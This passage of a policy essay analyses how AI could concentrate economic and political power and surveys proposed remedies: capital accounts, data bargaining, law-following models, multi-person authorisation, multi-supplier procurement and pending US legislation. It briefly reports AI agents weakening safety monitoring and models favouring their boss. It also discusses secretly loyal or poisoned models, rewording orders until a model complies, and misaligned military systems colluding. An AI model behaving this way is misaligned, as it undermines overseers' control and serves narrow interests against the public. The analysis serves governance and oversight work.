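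Anthropic does not yet recommend a particular tax. Its framework has three tiers, which depend mainly on unemployment:

- At about 5 per cent, it wants universal capital accounts, help with retraining, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles.
- At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the replacement of workers across all firms.
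- Above historical peaks, it lists taxes on AI use, a basic income and public investment funds as candidates for research.

Unemployment is a poor signal that workers have lost power, because in the earlier model the labour share falls from 60 to 13 per cent without anyone losing a job. The framework also advises governments to watch the labour share, but unemployment triggers its third tier, and by then workers might have much less leverage to win a tax.

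The capital accounts are meant to start early for this kind of reason. The federal government has already begun opening investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. Amodei notes that the accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to receive shares in AI companies.

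Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow slowly and cannot replace the income of people who lose their jobs soon. An account that began with $1,000 and grew by 7 per cent a year would hold about $3,400 after 18 years. Giving workers 41 per cent of capital income would require much larger deposits. The framework would also let people withdraw money to retrain or move house. That is humane, but people who lost work early would be the first to sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply to people who then gained control of large companies.

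A public fund can own shares on everyone's behalf and pay out some of the returns, which prevents people from selling their stakes. A government could build one quickly by requiring companies to issue new shares to it. If each year's new shares made up 5 per cent of the enlarged total, the fund would own about 40 per cent after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and investors might move their money to another country. Norway's oil fund avoids these problems because its money came from oil and it invests abroad.

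There is little evidence about which of these designs would work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on economic policy, about as much as the company took in every 26 hours in the third quarter. One aim of the research, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, is to test ways of giving workers a stake in AI before disruption arrives.

### Collective bargaining over data

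People could also demand payment for the information that AI companies use. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Companies that can collect and process it at scale then keep most of its value. The paper proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their rights and appoint organisations to negotiate for them. Those organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what it does with the resulting model.

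Sellers can get more by bargaining as a group than they could separately. Suppose, for example, that 100 news publishers cover mostly the same events. An AI developer would lose $100,000 if it had to do without any one of them, but $500 million if it had to do without them all. The publishers could get at most $10 million in total if they bargained separately, but up to $500 million if they bargained together.

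Competition law is an obstacle, because rival publishers that jointly set a price are engaging in price fixing. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to create legal safe harbours for such groups. The case for this exemption is better than the case for letting the leading AI companies agree to slow down, since the publishers are trying to balance the bargaining power of a stronger buyer.

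Australia tried something similar in 2021 with a law that let news publishers bargain together and pushed Google and Facebook to pay them. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, then signed deals, and in 2024 announced that it would not renew them. Facebook had more bargaining power because it could do without news more easily than the publishers could do without its readers.

AI developers may be in a similarly strong position. They already have copies of much of the public internet, they can generate synthetic data, and many of Anthropic's recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which depends less on new human writing. Bargaining should work best for information that developers cannot get elsewhere, such as fresh reporting, medical records or unpublished experiments. High prices for data would also hurt small developers most, because they have fewer sales over which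 to spread the cost. Vincent and colleagues call bargaining the shortest and perhaps only path to a less concentrated market. That seems too strong, because many people's data would give them little leverage.

### Whether income protects political influence

If workers kept 60 per cent of national income through dividends, they could still pay for political parties, newspapers and lawsuits. The $79 million that AI committees spent on the 2026 congressional elections was only about 50 cents per employed American. Collecting contributions from millions of workers is harder than coordinating a few owners, but unions and political parties have done it before.

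However, money does not replace workers' power to stop production by striking. Whoever pays a dividend can threaten to stop, and the recipients have nothing to withhold in response. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut, though Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible.

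Shares that people own personally are harder for a government to take away than a basic income paid from each year's taxes, because courts protect property. But a share of the profits does not necessarily come with a say in the company. Anthropic's founders, for example, will keep a majority of the votes on general matters after its listing, however many shares capital accounts buy. If a public fund did receive voting shares, a president who controlled the fund would gain power over the AI companies as their largest shareholder, in addition to the powers of the office. Having independent trustees or the account holders themselves cast the votes would reduce that danger.

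People who are paid to work keep more influence than people who are given the same amount of money. Anthropic's framework suggests using some of the wealth from AI to employ more people in teaching, health and care. Those workers could still organise and strike, and parents and patients would notice if they did. Their leverage would last only while people wanted human teachers and nurses, but it would not depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever paid them.

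All these protections depend on a government that obeys its courts. A ruler with an obedient automated police force could confiscate shares, stop dividends and arrest strikers, even if the country had shared its wealth widely.

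## Responses that limit who can command powerful AI

A ruler can confiscate shares or arrest strikers only if people or AI systems carry out the orders. Training, company rules and laws could limit which orders AI systems obey and who may give them.

### AI that puts the law above its owner

Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An AI agent in a tax office would collect taxes on a minister's instructions but refuse an order to audit a journalist for writing articles the minister disliked. A developer could train this by rewarding the model for distinguishing lawful orders from unlawful ones, much as developers already train models to refuse to help build weapons. Cotra would also require internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to retrain the model in secret.

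AI systems would have to refuse unlawful orders very reliably, because whoever gives an order can repeat it. A general whose officer refuses an unlawful order has to worry that the officer will tell others, but an AI agent can be restarted with no memory of the last attempt. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an official who rewords the order 100 times has a 63 per cent chance that the model will comply at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Repeated attempts would be riskier for the official if the system reported every refusal to an inspector outside the official's control.

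Wrongful refusals would also give an agency's managers a legitimate reason to ask for a more obedient model. If the model refused 1 per cent of lawful orders, an agency that gave it a million orders a day would face 10,000 wrongful refusals daily.

A law-following AI system could also help a leader spy on opponents if a loyal majority in parliament made the spying legal. Amodei therefore wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to answer to courts and legislation as well as to commanders. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about lawful orders, because an inspector who finds such a weapon in a police depot doesn't need to know what orders it received.

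### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires more than following the law. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed, and to refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do.

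*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec's five values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Earlier versions ruled out mass surveillance and the use of OpenAI's models to erode participation in civic life.

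A month after the revision, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic relies more than OpenAI on the model's judgement. That could help against a leader who concentrates power within the law, but a model that misjudged legitimacy could obstruct an elected government. A model that follows its users' intentions is more predictable, so more depends on where OpenAI draws the boundaries.

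Each company writes its own document and can rewrite it. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude not to resist retraining, even if the company is guilty of extreme misconduct. Claude may stop helping, but it may not deceive or sabotage anyone. This is sensible while nobody can verify that a model's judgement is good enough to justify resisting its makers, but it means Claude's refusal can only delay a leader who controls its training. The constitution covers only general-access models, and Anthropic has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

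There is little evidence about whether models would comply when it mattered. The models in *Loyalty Capture* favoured their boss unprompted, and OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring, misjudging what people had authorised, but neither case tested whether a model would refuse to help with a coup. A better test would give a model legitimate and illegitimate versions of the same order, attribute each version in turn to a mayor, a president and the developer's chief executive, and reword each order many times.

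### Requiring several people to agree

Some orders are too dangerous to leave to one person and a model's judgement. Multi-person authorisation requires several named people to approve such an order before a system acts on it. In American nuclear missile crews, for example, no single officer can launch a missile. An AI company could apply the same rule to changing a model's training, removing safeguards, or moving a large share of its computing power to a secret project.

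Suppose three approvers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an improper order. If all three must agree, the order has a 0.8 per cent chance of going through (0.2³). If two are enough, the chance is about 10 per cent. But requiring all three can delay an urgent safety fix. If each approver is independently unreachable 5 per cent of the time, requiring all three would delay the fix 14 per cent of the time, while requiring two would delay it less than 1 per cent of the time.

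These figures assume that the leader cannot choose the approvers. A chief executive who can replace anyone who refuses will find someone willing for each post after trying only five candidates on average. Similarly, the nuclear rule restrains the crews but not the president, who can order a launch alone.

At least one approver should therefore hold a post that the leader cannot take away. That approver might come from an independent body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its mission. Amodei thinks AI companies need more separation of power than other private firms and wants the industry to explore mechanisms that go further than the trust.

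### Buying government AI from several suppliers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues) advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would make it harder for a secret loyalty built into one provider's AI to spread through a whole army.

Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of selling robots with a secret loyalty. If an army buys from one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that all its robots are disloyal. If it buys equally from four, that chance falls to 1 in 160,000 (0.05⁴), but the chance that at least a quarter of the robots are disloyal rises to about 19 per cent. Buying from several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal robots can stop the disloyal ones. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, no single supplier should provide all the robots that guard the capital.

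The suppliers' models also have to be independent. Developers who train on one another's outputs, or on the same poisoned data, could give their models the same flaw. Cotra expects developers to train military AI systems in broadly similar ways, and she warns that misaligned systems in opposing armies might cooperate against both governments.

Having several AI suppliers helps protect a government from a disloyal company. It does less to protect citizens from the government, because a government that wants fewer restrictions can turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. One remedy is to require every supplier's models to refuse the same unlawful orders.

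Courts and legislatures could also buy AI separately from the executive. Amodei suggests extending this to the public, so that anyone facing prosecution or other hostile government action could use AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

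Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used internally, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general could have helped enforce it. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

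The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department suspend models in internal use as well as those on sale, according to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also have stopped states from passing some new AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision set a federal minimum and added recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI, as a category of catastrophic risk.

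Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As in the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would carry out the checks. The approval requirement would give officials a clear moment to intervene, but a leader who wanted exclusive use of a model would have no reason to release it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, covers that case better. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could make them "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The oversight requirement is about safety, but it could also keep people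 in the company who might notice or refuse an improper order.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A model that helped its owner gain power would be acting as intended, so other laws would have to cover the harm. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

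Two Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline promises civil penalties and due process. Earlier, in September, a coalition had asked the Senate for mandatory government standards in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

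### Amodei's plan and the voluntary accords

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. Under the speed limit, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

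This would affect power as well as safety. A three-month lead gives a company much less of an advantage if each round of automated research has to include a long wait, and evaluators could use the time to check whom the new model obeys. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but a later chief executive could end the arrangement.

Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the plan relies too little on other countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. A slowdown in democracies alone could also help an autocracy overtake them, which nonplus ranked as one of the most likely routes to rule by a few people.

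On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

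International efforts are weaker still. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed in November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

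| Measure | Binding in December 2026? | How it bears on power |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws in California and the EU | Yes | Reveal some internal use of models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not until 1 January 2027 | Will reveal some internal use of models |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Regulator could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | No, a bill | Officials decide which models a company may release |
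| SAFE AI Act | No, a draft | Tests internal models and can require human oversight |
| Amodei's November plan | No, a proposal | Limits how fast a leader can pull ahead |
| Amodei's June proposals on weapons | No, a proposal | Aim directly at the abuse of state power |
| White House Accord | No, voluntary | Auditors might notice misuse by a company |
| Paris Call | No, voluntary | Outside testers might notice misuse |
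| UN framework | No, not yet written | Could give other countries a say |

### A chief executive who wants a loyal model

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work together. The chief executive of a leading developer faces a bill that would break up her company. She orders the head of training to reward answers that make the bill look unwise and the company's products indispensable, and to tell nobody.

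The engineers would be the first to know. The head of training could refuse, but the chief executive could replace him. An employee could go to the board or a journalist, although California's whistleblower law might not protect an engineer who doesn't work on critical safety risks. If AI systems ran the training, a law-following model might not object, because companies may legally argue against bills. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution might refuse because the influence was secret, but the chief executive could then use a different model.

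Under multi-person authorisation, the training run could not go ahead until, say, the head of safety and an independent trustee approved it. She might avoid this by describing the change as routine product tuning, so the rule would have to cover every change to a released model's training and give the trustee access to the records. If she could dismiss both approvers, the rule would only delay her.

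Auditors hired under the White House Accord could compare how the model describes the company and its rivals. But the company would choose them, and its head might decide what they saw. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, so she could not dismiss them, though they would still need a standard that the model failed to meet. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but one that described its maker too favorably might not qualify.

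If the model reached the public, users might notice the bias, as they did when Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views. Customers could leave, and consumer protection agencies could investigate whether the company had deceived them. The board could dismiss the chief executive unless she controlled enough votes to replace the directors.

Now suppose the president made the request instead, and offered to approve the company's next model quickly if its current model favoured the governing party. The commerce secretary, who could block the model, works for the president, and the government's evaluators would report to the secretary. The chief executive would gain from keeping quiet. Employees, judges, state officials and foreign regulators would be best placed to expose or stop the plan.

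### When the government holds the off switch

The main objection to giving governments more control over AI is that an official who can block a model can also bargain over it. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, each month of delay would cost the company about $570 million at the third quarter's rate. A slow review would therefore be expensive enough to make the company negotiate, even if the official never refused approval.

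The United States already has something like this in practice. After OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, it got the administration's approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The MONITOR Act would give this kind of approval a legal basis, but officials could still abuse it.

Giving officials the power to direct AI models would be more dangerous than giving them the power to block new ones. People can keep using the old models when a new one is blocked. But if officials can tell every developer what its models should favour, they can give all the models the same political bias, and competition between developers no longer protects anyone. Nationalising the developers would give officials this kind of control.

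The danger exists even without a new law, since the government used existing powers to withdraw Anthropic's models in June. In August, senators asked for a law with clear standards to replace the voluntary review of models, so that companies and their customers would know the rules (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A good law could give officials less discretion than they have now.

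Listing the permitted reasons for blocking a model could limit that discretion. Amodei would allow only four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. His list leaves out concentration of power, but adding that phrase would give a president a vague excuse to block any company he disliked. A narrower rule would be safer, such as a ban on models that put one person's orders above the law or conceal whom they serve. Auditors could test for that without deciding who has too much power.

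Courts can check whether officials keep to such a list, but they may be slow. Almost six months passed between Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and Judge Lin's ruling against part of the government's action. Open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed models in less time. A law could let officials block a model at once but make the order lapse after two weeks unless a judge renewed it. The government would then have to justify blocking the model for longer, rather than leaving the company to prove its case while losing customers.

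Legislators can act sooner. Six days after the June export-control order, two Democrats and two Republicans sent the Commerce Department a letter asking it to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A letter cannot compel an answer, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can withhold money. Both tools are weaker when the president's party controls Congress and does not want to use them.

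Other proposals would spread oversight among more bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a single central regulator on practical and political grounds. It proposes competing private regulators that the government authorises and oversees. Developers who sign up with one would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Regulation would cover whole companies, including their internal models and business practices, which suits the problem of concentrated power better than testing one model at a time. But signing up would be voluntary, so a leading developer with something to hide could stay out.

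State governments can impose checks that AI companies cannot refuse. In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. State officials could act if a president protected a favoured developer, but they could also abuse their powers. It therefore makes sense to let many bodies inspect a company but require a court's approval for any lasting shutdown.

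*The Digital Gorilla* goes furthest, proposing checks and balances among people, states, enterprises and AI systems. It assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can already distribute power. The same assumption limits the other proposals, because a court order restrains a president only if officials, soldiers or the AI systems that replace them will carry it out. Governments would therefore have to design those systems to obey the courts before automating the police and the army, while people who could refuse an unlawful order still held those jobs.
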